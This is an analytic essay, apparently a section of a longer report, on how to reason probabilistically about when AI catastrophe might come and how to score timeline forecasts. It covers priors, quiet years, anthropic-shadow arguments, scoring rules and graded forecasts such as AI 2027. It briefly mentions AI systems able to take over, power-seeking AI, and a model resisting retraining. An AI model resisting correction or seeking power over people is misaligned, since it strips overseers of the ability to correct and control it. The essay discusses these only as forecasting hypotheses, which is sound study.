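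How far they should move depends on how much weight they give the other side. For example, someone who assumes a constant hazard and a median of five years gives the next five years a 50% chance. Giving equal weight to an expert with a 20-year median lowers this to 33%, while giving that expert a quarter of the total weight lowers it only to 41%. Ord's argument requires close to equal weight. Someone who has found a definite mistake in the other expert's reasons can justify giving them less weight. Finding the reasons unpersuasive is not enough, because the other expert can usually say the same.

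Averaging forecasts can also put more probability on both early and late catastrophe than a middle forecast does. Suppose that three forecasters assume constant hazards, with medians of 5, 20 and 80 years. Their probabilities of catastrophe within five years are 50%, 16% and 4%, which average 23%. Their probabilities of a wait of more than a century are almost zero, 3% and 42%, which average 15%. The median of the averaged curve is about 17 years, still close to the middle forecaster's 20.

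So averaging puts more probability on early dates than a typical member of the group does, and here it adds even more to late dates. It can't make the group as a whole more urgent than its members, because the result for any date is the mean of their probabilities. But one person can dominate that mean. The forecaster with the five-year median contributes 17 of the 23 percentage points. A reader who gives that forecaster only a 10% chance of being right, and splits the rest equally between the other two, gets 14%.

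Taking the median forecast for each date instead would discard both extremes, giving 16% for the next five years and 3% for more than a century. The mean makes sense if each forecaster is about equally likely to be right, but the median is safer if some of the extreme answers are careless. A fair report gives both, since the choice changes the near-term figure by almost half.

### Arrival forecasts in late 2026

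Lifland and colleagues give the earliest dates of any recent forecast. They think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this only a 50% chance before 2029. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks they are right to move earlier but puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%. Scott Alexander has a broader distribution. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and leaves 25% for dates after 2045, partly because he might be fundamentally wrong.

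| What arrives | Who and when | Median | Other points on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher, if nobody deliberately slows development | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 2027 | |
| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, on the same condition | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| AI better than humans at every cognitive task | participants in the AI Futures Project survey, 2025 | 2030 | |
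| AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Alexander, June 2026 | 2034 | 25% by 2027, 75% by 2045 |
| AI able to take over if misaligned, and doubling the rate of progress | Ord, 2026 | 2038 | 80% interval of 3 to 100 years |
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 | |
| Full automation of remote work | Ege Erdil, as Forethought reports | 2045 | |
| Every occupation fully automatable | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 | |

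Within a five-year period, the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five, according to a graph that Forethought reproduces. Ord adds that the site's current distribution is also very broad.

Some of the differences in the table arise because the forecasts answer different questions. AI researchers' two answers are 56 years apart, while their date for every task is only 15 years from Lifland and colleagues' date for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts, like Jurkovic's even odds of a catastrophe, also assume no deliberate slowdown, so a reader who thinks one likely should give lower probabilities.

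The AI researchers answered almost two years before the newest forecasts in the table. Their median for HLMI moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so it might be even earlier today. Portfolio reports that only about 10% of the people invited replied, and that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The missing researchers would not necessarily have given more accurate dates.

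### A checklist for a fair prior

Finally, a prior should not depend on the size of the stakes. Ord thinks some of the dispute about dates comes from people describing different parts of similar probability distributions. People who are worried about catastrophe or excited about AI talk about the next few years because an early arrival would matter so much, while more cautious people talk about later years because those are more likely. Both groups can be right, as long as they don't treat an early arrival as more probable because it would matter more.

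If high stakes raise the probability a person gives to early arrival, the stakes count twice in that person's plans. Someone who gives early arrival a 20% chance and thinks preparing for it is twice as valuable as preparing for late arrival should give it a third of the weight in their plans. If they have already raised the 20% to 33% because the stakes are high, doubling its importance gives it half the weight. Ord warns against the reverse mistake, in which a mayor hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also find it credible that it won't.

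| Test | Failure that favours urgency | Failure that favours delay |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the same event? | Treating the date for automated AI research as the date for AI that can take over | Treating the date when AI can do every last job as the date when it becomes dangerous |
| Does the count start on the same date? | Counting years of failure from the latest breakthrough | Counting years when nobody was trying |
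| Is there room for "never"? | Spreading the full 100% over future dates | Giving "never" a large share only because AI hasn't arrived yet |
| Does each piece of evidence count once? | Adding METR's findings to a forecast that already uses them | Lowering the first-trial probability because of past failures, then counting the failures again |
| Are the stakes kept out? | Raising the chance of an early arrival because it would leave little time to prepare | Lowering it because preparation is expensive, or because a missed date would be embarrassing |
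| Does the result appear under several shapes? | Showing only a log-uniform curve with a very short minimum wait | Showing only a curve that rules out the next few years |

A forecaster who passes these tests has to say more than "20 years". They might say that, counting from the end of 2026, there is a 20% chance that AI able to take over never arrives, and that if it does arrive, the median wait is 20 years. Under the four priors at the start of this section, the chance that it arrives within five years is then between 10% and 22%.

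## How do quiet years and resolved predictions change the odds?

Once someone has a prior, every passing year changes it, even if nothing happens. Suppose the hazard of an existential catastrophe is 0.2 a year under a simple version of the near-term hypothesis and 0.02 a year under a long-term version. Someone gives the two hypotheses even odds, ignores for now the possibility that no catastrophe ever comes, and then sees three years pass without one.

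The chance of three years without a catastrophe is exp(−0.6), or 55%, under the near-term hypothesis and exp(−0.06), or 94%, under the long-term one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.58, and the probability of the near-term hypothesis falls from 50% to 37%. The risk over the next five years is 63% under the near-term hypothesis and 10% under the long-term one, so the weighted average falls from 36% to 29%.

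Three quiet years are evidence against the near-term hypothesis, but they come nowhere near refuting it. Lowering its probability to 5% would take a little over 16 quiet years.

Quiet years are much weaker evidence about whether a catastrophe will come late or never. If the starting probabilities are 20% for near-term, 40% for long-term and 40% for no catastrophe, then after three quiet years they are 12%, 42% and 45%. The odds of a late catastrophe versus none have hardly changed, and halving them would take about 35 quiet years.

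### Hazards that start late

Most people who expect an early catastrophe expect the hazard to stay close to zero until AI crosses some threshold of capability, such as being able to do AI research without human help, and to be high afterwards. If a catastrophe is practically impossible before the threshold under every hypothesis, then quiet years before it are equally likely under every hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and those years don't change the odds.

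The hypotheses differ about when AI will cross the threshold. Suppose the yearly hazard of crossing is 0.25 under the near-term hypothesis and 0.03 under the long-term one, and the hazard of catastrophe after crossing is 0.5 under both. If the two hypotheses start at even odds, three years without a catastrophe can lead to quite different conclusions.

| What people know after three years without a catastrophe | Likelihood ratio, near-term to long-term | Near-term hypothesis |
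|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the threshold | 0.75 | 43% |
| AI has not crossed the threshold | 0.52 | 34% |
| AI crossed it during the third year | 4.8 | 83% |

All three rows describe the same quiet years, but people who watch only for catastrophes learn the least from them. Watching the threshold as well can change someone's odds a lot in either direction. None of this tests how dangerous crossing the threshold is, because that would require seeing what happens afterwards.

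A prediction that AI will become dangerous only later is fair if there is a reason why weaker AI could not do the damage, and if the forecaster has said in advance what the threshold is and how likely AI is to cross it by various dates. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI supplies such a reason, since it concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as strategy and persuasion. AI below that level doesn't test the argument.

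Appealing to a threshold becomes an excuse when someone proposes the threshold only after the quiet years, or moves it whenever AI reaches it. They might say that the danger starts when AI writes most software, then when AI runs experiments, and then when AI runs a company. Each version may be reasonable alone, but a person who can always switch to the next one never has to lower their probability of an early catastrophe. Under Bayes' rule, if crossing the threshold on time would raise that probability, failing to cross it on time must lower the probability.

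The same goes for evidence from present systems. Carlsmith recalls overhearing a worried researcher say in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. If a model's resistance to retraining counts as a sign of danger, then a simple fix for that resistance has to count as reassurance. A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by deciding, each time AI acquires an ability, that that ability was never the one that mattered.

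That is why people need to name the threshold beforehand, in terms that let both sides recognise when it has been crossed. "AI becomes really powerful" is too vague. A usable prediction would be "By the end of 2028, a leading company will have run its AI research for six months without human researchers", and each side would state its probability.

### When the next step gets likelier and the total falls

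After a quiet year, some people warn that the coming year is more dangerous than the last. This can be consistent, even if it can sound like a refusal to learn. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, explain why with the example of a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and if it is there, each drawer is equally likely to hold it. The owner opens the drawers one after another and finds nothing.

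| Drawers opened | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Each empty drawer makes it more likely that the letter is outside the desk, but also leaves fewer drawers to search. With n drawers, a starting probability L that the letter is in the desk, and i failed searches, the chance that the letter is in the desk is L(n − i)/(n − Li), and the chance that it is in the next drawer is L/(n − Li). As i grows, the first probability falls and the second rises, until they are equal when only one drawer is left.

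Falk and colleagues also describe a geneticist whose dean had said he might phone between ten and eleven. The geneticist was putting flies to sleep, one bottle at a time, and an interruption would have let them wake up and escape. By half past ten, he rightly thought the dean was less likely to call at all, but he was also right to be more nervous about starting each new bottle.

Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to an AI catastrophe in the next ten years, with each year equally likely, and a 40% chance to none ever happening. The chance for the first year is 6%. After five quiet years, the chance for the coming year rises to 8.6%, while the chance of any catastrophe falls to 43%. This person can therefore consistently become more alert and less pessimistic at the same time, but quiet years alone don't justify raising both figures.

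The rise depends on the shape of the prior, which here spreads the probability evenly over a fixed period and so makes the end of that period a deadline. Suppose the person instead gives 60% to a constant hazard of 0.2 a year and 40% to no hazard. The chance for the coming year then falls from 11% to 6% after five quiet years. Someone who says that each quiet year makes the next one more dangerous should be able to say when the period ends, and what they will think if it ends quietly. The uniform prior over 40 years has the same fault as the searcher Falk and colleagues describe, who starts out certain that the object is there and stays certain however many places turn out to be empty.

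### Expecting to become more worried

In a later essay, Carlsmith discusses a related problem, which he calls predictable updating. He noticed that many people become much more worried about AI each time a better model comes out, even if they had expected better models. If they expected those models, they should have been more worried already.

As with the METR question, a person's present probability should already average over what they may come to believe, but it can still be obvious which way it will probably move. Carlsmith imagines someone who gives an 80% chance to a future model being "scary smart", and who would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Their present figure should be 42%. They can expect, with 80% confidence, that it will rise to 50%, because this is balanced by the less likely but much larger fall to 10%.

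Some people with fairly low estimates should expect their worry to rise and then fall. In an example Carlsmith credits to the AI Impacts researcher Katja Grace, a passenger in a boat on a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, the passenger will see a sign saying so after one mile. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill. The passenger's risk of death starts at 8% and rises to 10% if no sign appears. It will then most likely drop to nothing once the boat has gone over a small waterfall.

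Transformative AI could follow this pattern for someone who thinks it will probably arrive and probably turn out well. As it gets closer, the chance that it never arrives shrinks, so the risk of catastrophe goes up. The pattern requires that people can't find out much about how dangerous the AI is before it arrives. If tests of earlier systems show whether later ones will obey their developers, the worry may start to fall well before then.

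The worry can rise only so far for this reason. The boat's passenger can go from 8% to 10% when the sign fails to appear, but can't jump to 50% without seeing something surprising. The sceptics in the 2023 debate already expected very capable AI this century, so its arrival alone should raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.12% to about 0.13%. A sceptic who expects to put the risk at 5% on the day it arrives should already put it higher than 0.12%.

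Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. His 5% estimate in 2021 included a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by 2070. Dividing 5% by 65% gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if those systems exist, so he would have been about 92% confident of avoiding it even when faced with machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. When he thought about it, he didn't expect to be nearly that confident.

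Very low estimates are hard to hold consistently because they require near certainty that no future evidence will raise them many times over. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the probability of AI doom at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone who holds that estimate can expect at most a one in 10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that would raise it above 0.2%. The same constraint applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone at 99.99% must be at least 99% sure that their estimate will never drop to 99%.

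A coherent person also can't expect to swing back and forth indefinitely. A rise from 20% to 30% can be at most two-thirds likely in advance, and a fall back to 20% at most seven-eighths likely. The chance of ten of these round trips in a row is therefore less than half a per cent. Carlsmith admits that his worry goes up and down from day to day, and he considers whether this is simply because people can keep only some of the evidence in mind at once.

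Carlsmith advises someone whose estimate has jumped to say "oops" and keep the better estimate, instead of holding it down to look consistent. That is sensible, because consistency with a wrong number has little value. But if a forecaster changes their mind because they had never thought the question through, other people can learn very little about AI from the change. A record of evidence should therefore count what happened in the world, and not the forecaster's change of mind as a further event.

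### Nobody records their own extinction

The survival example assumes that three quiet years count as evidence in the ordinary way. One might object that they can't, because anyone around to count them will necessarily find that humanity survived them.

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) make this objection to the usual estimates of natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Imagine 200 worlds, each with a 50% chance of a huge eruption within a million years and a 10% chance that humanity survives one. About 100 worlds have no eruption, and humanity survives in about ten of the rest. Only one in eleven of the 110 worlds with people left to study the rocks has had an eruption, so the survivors would estimate the chance at 9%, too low by a factor of 5.5. The deadlier the event, the larger the error, and for an event that always kills everyone, Ćirković and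 colleagues conclude that past survival gives no basis for an estimate. They call the region of history that nobody could have survived to see the "anthropic shadow".

If that conclusion carried over to AI, three quiet years would have a likelihood ratio of 1 instead of 0.58, at least for extinction.

Thomas (2024) gives the fullest reply in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He agrees that people who know the true chance of an eruption should expect to find fewer eruptions in their past than that chance suggests. But people who study the record know how many eruptions there were and want to find the chance. They also know that humanity has lasted a long time, which would be very unlikely if deadly eruptions were common. Thomas thinks the argument for a shadow leaves out this second piece of evidence.

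The same example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose humanity has survived eleven periods, with one eruption, and the chance of an eruption per period is either 1/2 or 1/11. Surviving eleven periods is about 281 times as likely if the chance is 1/11. Given survival, finding one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely if the chance is 1/2, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Together they favour 1/11 by about 72 to 1. A coin that landed heads once in eleven tosses would give the same ratio, because the 10% chance of surviving an eruption cancels out.

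Thomas also imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and studies the Earth. An eruption on Earth could not have prevented her from existing, so she can treat the Earth's survival as ordinary evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts about the planet's history. The only difference is that each knows which of the two they are, and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect how likely they think deadly eruptions are.

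The shadow seems convincing by analogy with a fishing net that has six-inch holes. A catch with no small fish is little evidence about whether the pond has any, because the net would have let them through. Thomas answers that this depends on why the holes are big. If someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the holes are themselves evidence that there are no small ones. In the same way, the existence of anyone on Earth to look at the record is itself evidence that catastrophes are rare.

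*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also concludes that counting past catastrophes is probably fine, though its author says he may be missing something because so many clever people accept the shadow. Thomas's argument could still be challenged, since it relies on the principle that people should match their confidence to known chances in ordinary situations, which he expects some philosophers to dispute. A version of the shadow also survives if one assumes that there are many inhabited worlds and adopts an unusual rule about which observers to count oneself among. Those are large assumptions to make in order to ignore three quiet years, so the likelihood ratio of 0.58 should stand.

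The dispute matters less for AI than for asteroids. Ćirković and colleagues point out that deep history contains little information about dangers that people create. Extinction is also the only catastrophe that leaves no witnesses. People would still be there to observe a smaller disaster, or a permanent loss of control that humanity survived.

A gradual loss of control poses a different problem because the years may only look quiet. The absence of a disaster is no evidence against the path that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Better evidence would come from tracking quantities that should change along the way, such as the share of output paid as wages or the share of public revenue that comes from taxing wages.

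### Scoring forecasts with a date

Forecasts about smaller events can shift the odds much faster than quiet years can. Suppose two hypotheses start at even odds, and an event has a 40% chance of happening by a stated deadline under the first and a 5% chance under the second. If the event doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.95, or 0.63, and the probability of the first hypothesis falls from 50% to 39%. If it happens, the ratio is 0.40/0.05, or 8, and the probability rises to 89%.

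The log score expresses the same comparison in points. A forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If the event doesn't happen, the 40% forecast scores −0.51 and the 5% forecast scores −0.05. If it happens, they score −0.92 and −3.00. The difference between two forecasters' scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so adding the differences over independent questions is equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

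The lopsided result is fair because the 5% forecaster usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot. It takes five events that don't happen to outweigh one that does. If one of five such events happens, the odds still move slightly towards the person who said 40%, although a journalist could truthfully report that four of the five things that person warned about never happened.

A scoring rule is "proper" if people get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe. The log score is proper. A rule that scores people by the probability they gave to the true answer is not, since someone who believes 60% would do best by claiming 100%. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the rule in use at Good Judgement Open and several similar sites was not proper, so a forecaster with correct beliefs could sometimes do better by entering something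 else. Under the log score, someone who gives 0% to an event that happens loses infinitely many points, so nobody should give 0% to anything that might happen.

A forecasting score measures the forecaster's judgement and is only indirect evidence about the hypothesis. A person can expect an early catastrophe and also have poor judgement about next year's models. A missed forecast lowers the odds on the near-term hypothesis only if the predicted event was more likely under that hypothesis than under its rivals. This is usually not true of forecasts about a company's share price.

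### Questions that are still open

Many forecasts about AI have deadlines that haven't passed. Statisticians call such cases "censored", because we know only that the wait is longer than the time elapsed so far. That time is still evidence, even though the forecasts haven't failed. Suppose the 40% and 5% forecasts have a deadline four years away and a constant hazard up to then. If nothing has happened after two years, the likelihood ratio is 0.79, compared with 0.63 if nothing happens in all four. If both forecasters expected most of the risk in the fourth year, the two-year ratio would be closer to 1. Forecasters therefore need to give probabilities for earlier dates as well as for the deadline.

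Leaving out open questions can reverse the result, because most questions with a deadline, like the METR question, can be settled early only by a "yes". Suppose that halfway to the deadline, one of 20 independent questions like the one above has been settled "yes" and the other 19 are still open. Counting only the settled question gives odds of nearly nine to one in favour of the 40% forecaster, but counting the open ones as well gives odds of nearly nine to one against.

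In the long run, the imbalance instead favors people who expect transformative AI late. Those who expect it soon can be proved wrong within a few years, while someone who expects it in 2080 can go decades without being proved wrong. After a few years, the record may contain many failed near-term forecasts and no failed long-term ones, only because the long-term dates haven't arrived. A failed near-term forecast should lose only the probability it put on the time that has passed. If someone gave a 20% chance of arrival within five years and it doesn't happen, their likelihood ratio is 0.8 against a rival who gave it no chance in those years.

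It also helps to ask people with long-term views for predictions about the next few years. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption, for instance, affects how many working hours we should expect people to spend using AI in 2028. If their side predicts that number now, it can gain or lose credibility as quickly as the side that expects rapid change.

### Forecasts too distant to score

Some claims have no useful short-term consequences, or people can't agree on what those consequences are. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback about accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

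They recommend reciprocal scoring, which, like some of the bonuses in the 2022 tournament, rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on. There is some evidence that the method works. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to it and paid others for predicting checkable outcomes, using a proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group.

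That experiment had to use questions that could be resolved, so it can't show that the method works for questions about 2100. If all the forecasters share a mistaken assumption, each does best by predicting that the others will make the same mistake. If they belong to two camps, as in the 2023 debate, the answer depends on who is on the panel. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that the gains may be modest and may not extend beyond one to five years.

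Reciprocal scoring also adds no observation of the world, so it can't supply a likelihood ratio between the near-term and long-term hypotheses. It is most useful here before anyone knows the answers, when it can encourage people to think carefully about how likely each observation would be under each hypothesis, including the ones they reject.

### Rules for a shared evidence record

A shared evidence record is one list of observations with a probability for each under every hypothesis. For the list to be fair, people have to settle several things before the results come in:

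- Each entry names an event, a deadline and a person or body who will decide whether it happened. If the forecast assumes something, such as no deliberate slowdown, the entry says how to tell whether the assumption held. If it didn't, the entry is void and counts neither as a hit nor as a miss.
- Supporters of each hypothesis write down their own probabilities, including supporters of the no-catastrophe hypothesis. Those who expect early, safe AI give separate figures from those who expect no transformative AI, because they disagree about almost everything that will happen before 2030.
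- Every side proposes entries, and nobody removes one later for being dull or embarrassing. Events that fail to happen stay on the list along with those that do.
- Anyone who claims a delayed hazard enters the threshold as an event of its own, with probabilities for several dates.
- Entries that are likely to succeed or fail together get a joint probability.

Writing the probabilities down in advance matters because people are bad at ignoring what they know. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the gold standard for testing AI forecasters is to ask about unresolved questions, wait for the answers and then score the predictions. Tests on past events can fail because later information leaks into the forecast. A person asked today what the near-term hypothesis would have implied in 2021 is at least as likely to be influenced by later information.

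The rule about joint probabilities can make a large difference. Suppose two events each have a 40% chance under one hypothesis and 5% under another, and neither happens. Each failure has a ratio of 0.60/0.95, or 0.63, and multiplying the two ratios gives 0.40. But if both events depended on the same breakthrough, the first side might say that once one event had failed to happen, the chance of the other was only 10%, and the second side might lower theirs to 4%. The ratio for the pair is then 0.63 × 0.90/0.96, or 0.59, so the second failure adds very little. The same calculation stops two closely related successes, each with a ratio of 40%/5%, from counting as 8 × 8.

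A record like this won't make people agree about priors, and they may still argue over the probabilities each side enters. But they will have those arguments before anyone knows who will benefit from them.

### A checkpoint in 2028

A mid-2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, shows how hard it is to write a good checkpoint. It proposes that people who worry about AI doom pause and seriously reconsider that focus if 2028 comes and the situation "feels basically like it does today". The proposal is meant as a "stop loss order", which in finance is an advance instruction to sell if a price falls too far. The author suspects that some of the alarm comes from emotional pain that people project onto the world. If so, the author expects people in 2028 to say that the dates have slipped a little but AGI is just around the corner, and to carry on as before.

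The author was right to commit to a date years in advance, but the condition is too vague to score. The author more or less admits this, having no precise definition of "basically like it does today". In January 2028 readers would have to remember how mid-2025 felt and compare it with a present they have had time to get used to. Carlsmith describes how mundane a feared ability can seem once it exists and everyday troubles like back pain continue. Growing alarm would not settle much either. In the desk-drawer example, the risk for the coming year can rise while the total risk falls, so someone who feels more urgency each year may be reasoning well or badly.

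The choice of date is also a problem. A commenter objected that most people with fairly short timelines consider 2032 to 2037 the most likely period and don't expect anything terrible by 2028. Suppose one forecaster gave a 10% chance to transformative AI by the start of 2028 and a rival gave 1%. If you had thought each equally likely to be right and it hasn't arrived by then, the first forecaster's chance of being right falls only from 50% to 48%. Had the first forecaster given it 50%, that chance would fall to 34%. Reaching January 2028 without transformative AI would therefore seriously test only the most urgent forecasts. The rest need checkpoints in the 2030s.

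The author also expects a dispute about the *AI 2027* scenario. If its events don't happen, its supporters could say that the warning worked. That might be true, but they can fairly claim it only if they said beforehand what a successful warning would look like, such as a law or an agreement that limits how much computing power companies use for training. If nothing of that kind has happened by 2028, the forecast was wrong.

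A version that people could score would replace the feeling with each side's probabilities for perhaps ten events that could happen by 1 January 2028. The events might concern how long a task AI can complete reliably, whether any large company does its AI research without people, and how much of the working day people spend using AI. It would also state how far the probability of the near-term hypothesis has to fall before its supporters change their plans, which depends on the stakes as well as the odds.

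## How have early and late forecasts fared, and are the forecasters biased?

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute was able to score 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament. They covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Its examples are three tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

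| Question | Experts' chance of what happened | Superforecasters' chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four questions were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. Someone who started with even odds on which group better understood AI progress would then be more than 98% sure it was the experts.

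### Why the real weight is much smaller

The four questions were far from independent, because all the outcomes depended largely on language models improving faster than people expected. A superforecaster who learned in 2022 how well AI would do on MATH would have raised their other three forecasts too. Suppose this news had moved the experts to 60% on MMLU and the superforecasters to 40%. The MMLU ratio would then fall from 3.5 to 1.5. If the last two ratios shrank similarly, to 1.2 and 1.7, the combined ratio would be about 7 to 1. These adjusted figures are invented, since nobody asked the participants for joint probabilities, but the true combined ratio is probably closer to 7 than to 65.

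The four questions are also a small part of the record. Across all 38, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air was 60 times the actual amount, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. The AI questions should still count for more when the subject is AI.

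Neither group did better than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, also concluded that models do better than expert judgement. Neither rule is much help in forecasting a catastrophe, though. The no-change rule, for example, would be right every year until the catastrophe happened.

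Accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about risk by 2100, which is the most important finding for p(doom). A reader therefore can't use the forecasters' accuracy up to 2025 to choose between the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction and the experts' 3%. Fast progress on mathematics tests was also about as likely if early powerful AI turns out well as if it causes a catastrophe.

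The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

### How people with early dates did in 2025

If people who expect early danger tend to exaggerate, their forecasts of AI progress should be too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a way to check this, using a survey of 421 people. AI Digest ran the survey, and most respondents heard about it through the publication's newsletter and social media posts. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human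 extinction.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity puzzles) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
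| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The group's forecasts of AI abilities were about right or too low, except for software repairs, where they were too high. They underestimated revenue by almost half. Many assumed it would double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. They overestimated public concern the most, as one might expect from people who are worried themselves.

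In the survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 made bolder predictions about benchmarks than people with later dates, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect AGI to take decades, because they think benchmarks show little about real work. A year of benchmark results can't settle how much benchmarks show about real work, which Epoch AI cites as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil.

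Other people with early dates did much worse. *2025 in AI predictions* collects several of their claims. Elon Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which is rated mostly false there. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, in 2025, and none did. Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of the year. Claims like these get attention because they are extreme, so they are a poor guide to how people who predict early dates do in general.

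### How fast AI 2027 is coming true

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) contains enough numerical predictions for readers to compare the scenario with events. The forecasters graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), estimating how fast each quantity was moving as a percentage of its pace in the scenario. They put the overall pace at about 65%, and judged most of the scenario's descriptions of AI products and research to be on schedule.

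Progress varied widely across the scenario's measures. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company's in the scenario. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. AI also sped up software research less than the scenario implied. The gap is mainly due to the starting speed-up, which the authors now think they overestimated.

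The 65% depends a good deal on the method of averaging. It comes from averaging within each category first, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise dominate. Averaging the predictions directly gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. The score for METR's measure of task length was 1.04 or 0.66, depending on whether the prediction is taken from the model's central path or from the originally published graph, which contained an error.

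In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI had sped up since the first grading, because the AI Futures Project had removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and some of those about computing power. The update also recorded two clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, as the scenario predicted it would, and the survey chosen to measure public attention to AI showed no increase. Lifland and colleagues calculate that by November, AI was five months ahead of the scenario on one measure, METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Ramez Naam disputes this, using data on real work inside AI companies.

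Progress at 65% of the pace of a very fast scenario is still fast. At that rate, the scenario's takeoff, which runs through 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With an allowance for slower growth in computing power and staff, the estimate moves to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. If a sceptic had expected progress at 20% of the scenario's pace, a result of 65% would be closer to the scenario than to the sceptic's forecast. Most sceptics published no comparable numbers, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio between the near-term hypothesis and its rivals.

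The scenario's safety claims have the same problem. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that nobody can yet grade a claim that a model is aligned the way they can grade a revenue forecast. The graded part of *AI 2027* therefore tests its claims about how fast AI improves, but hardly tests its claims about whether AI turns on people.

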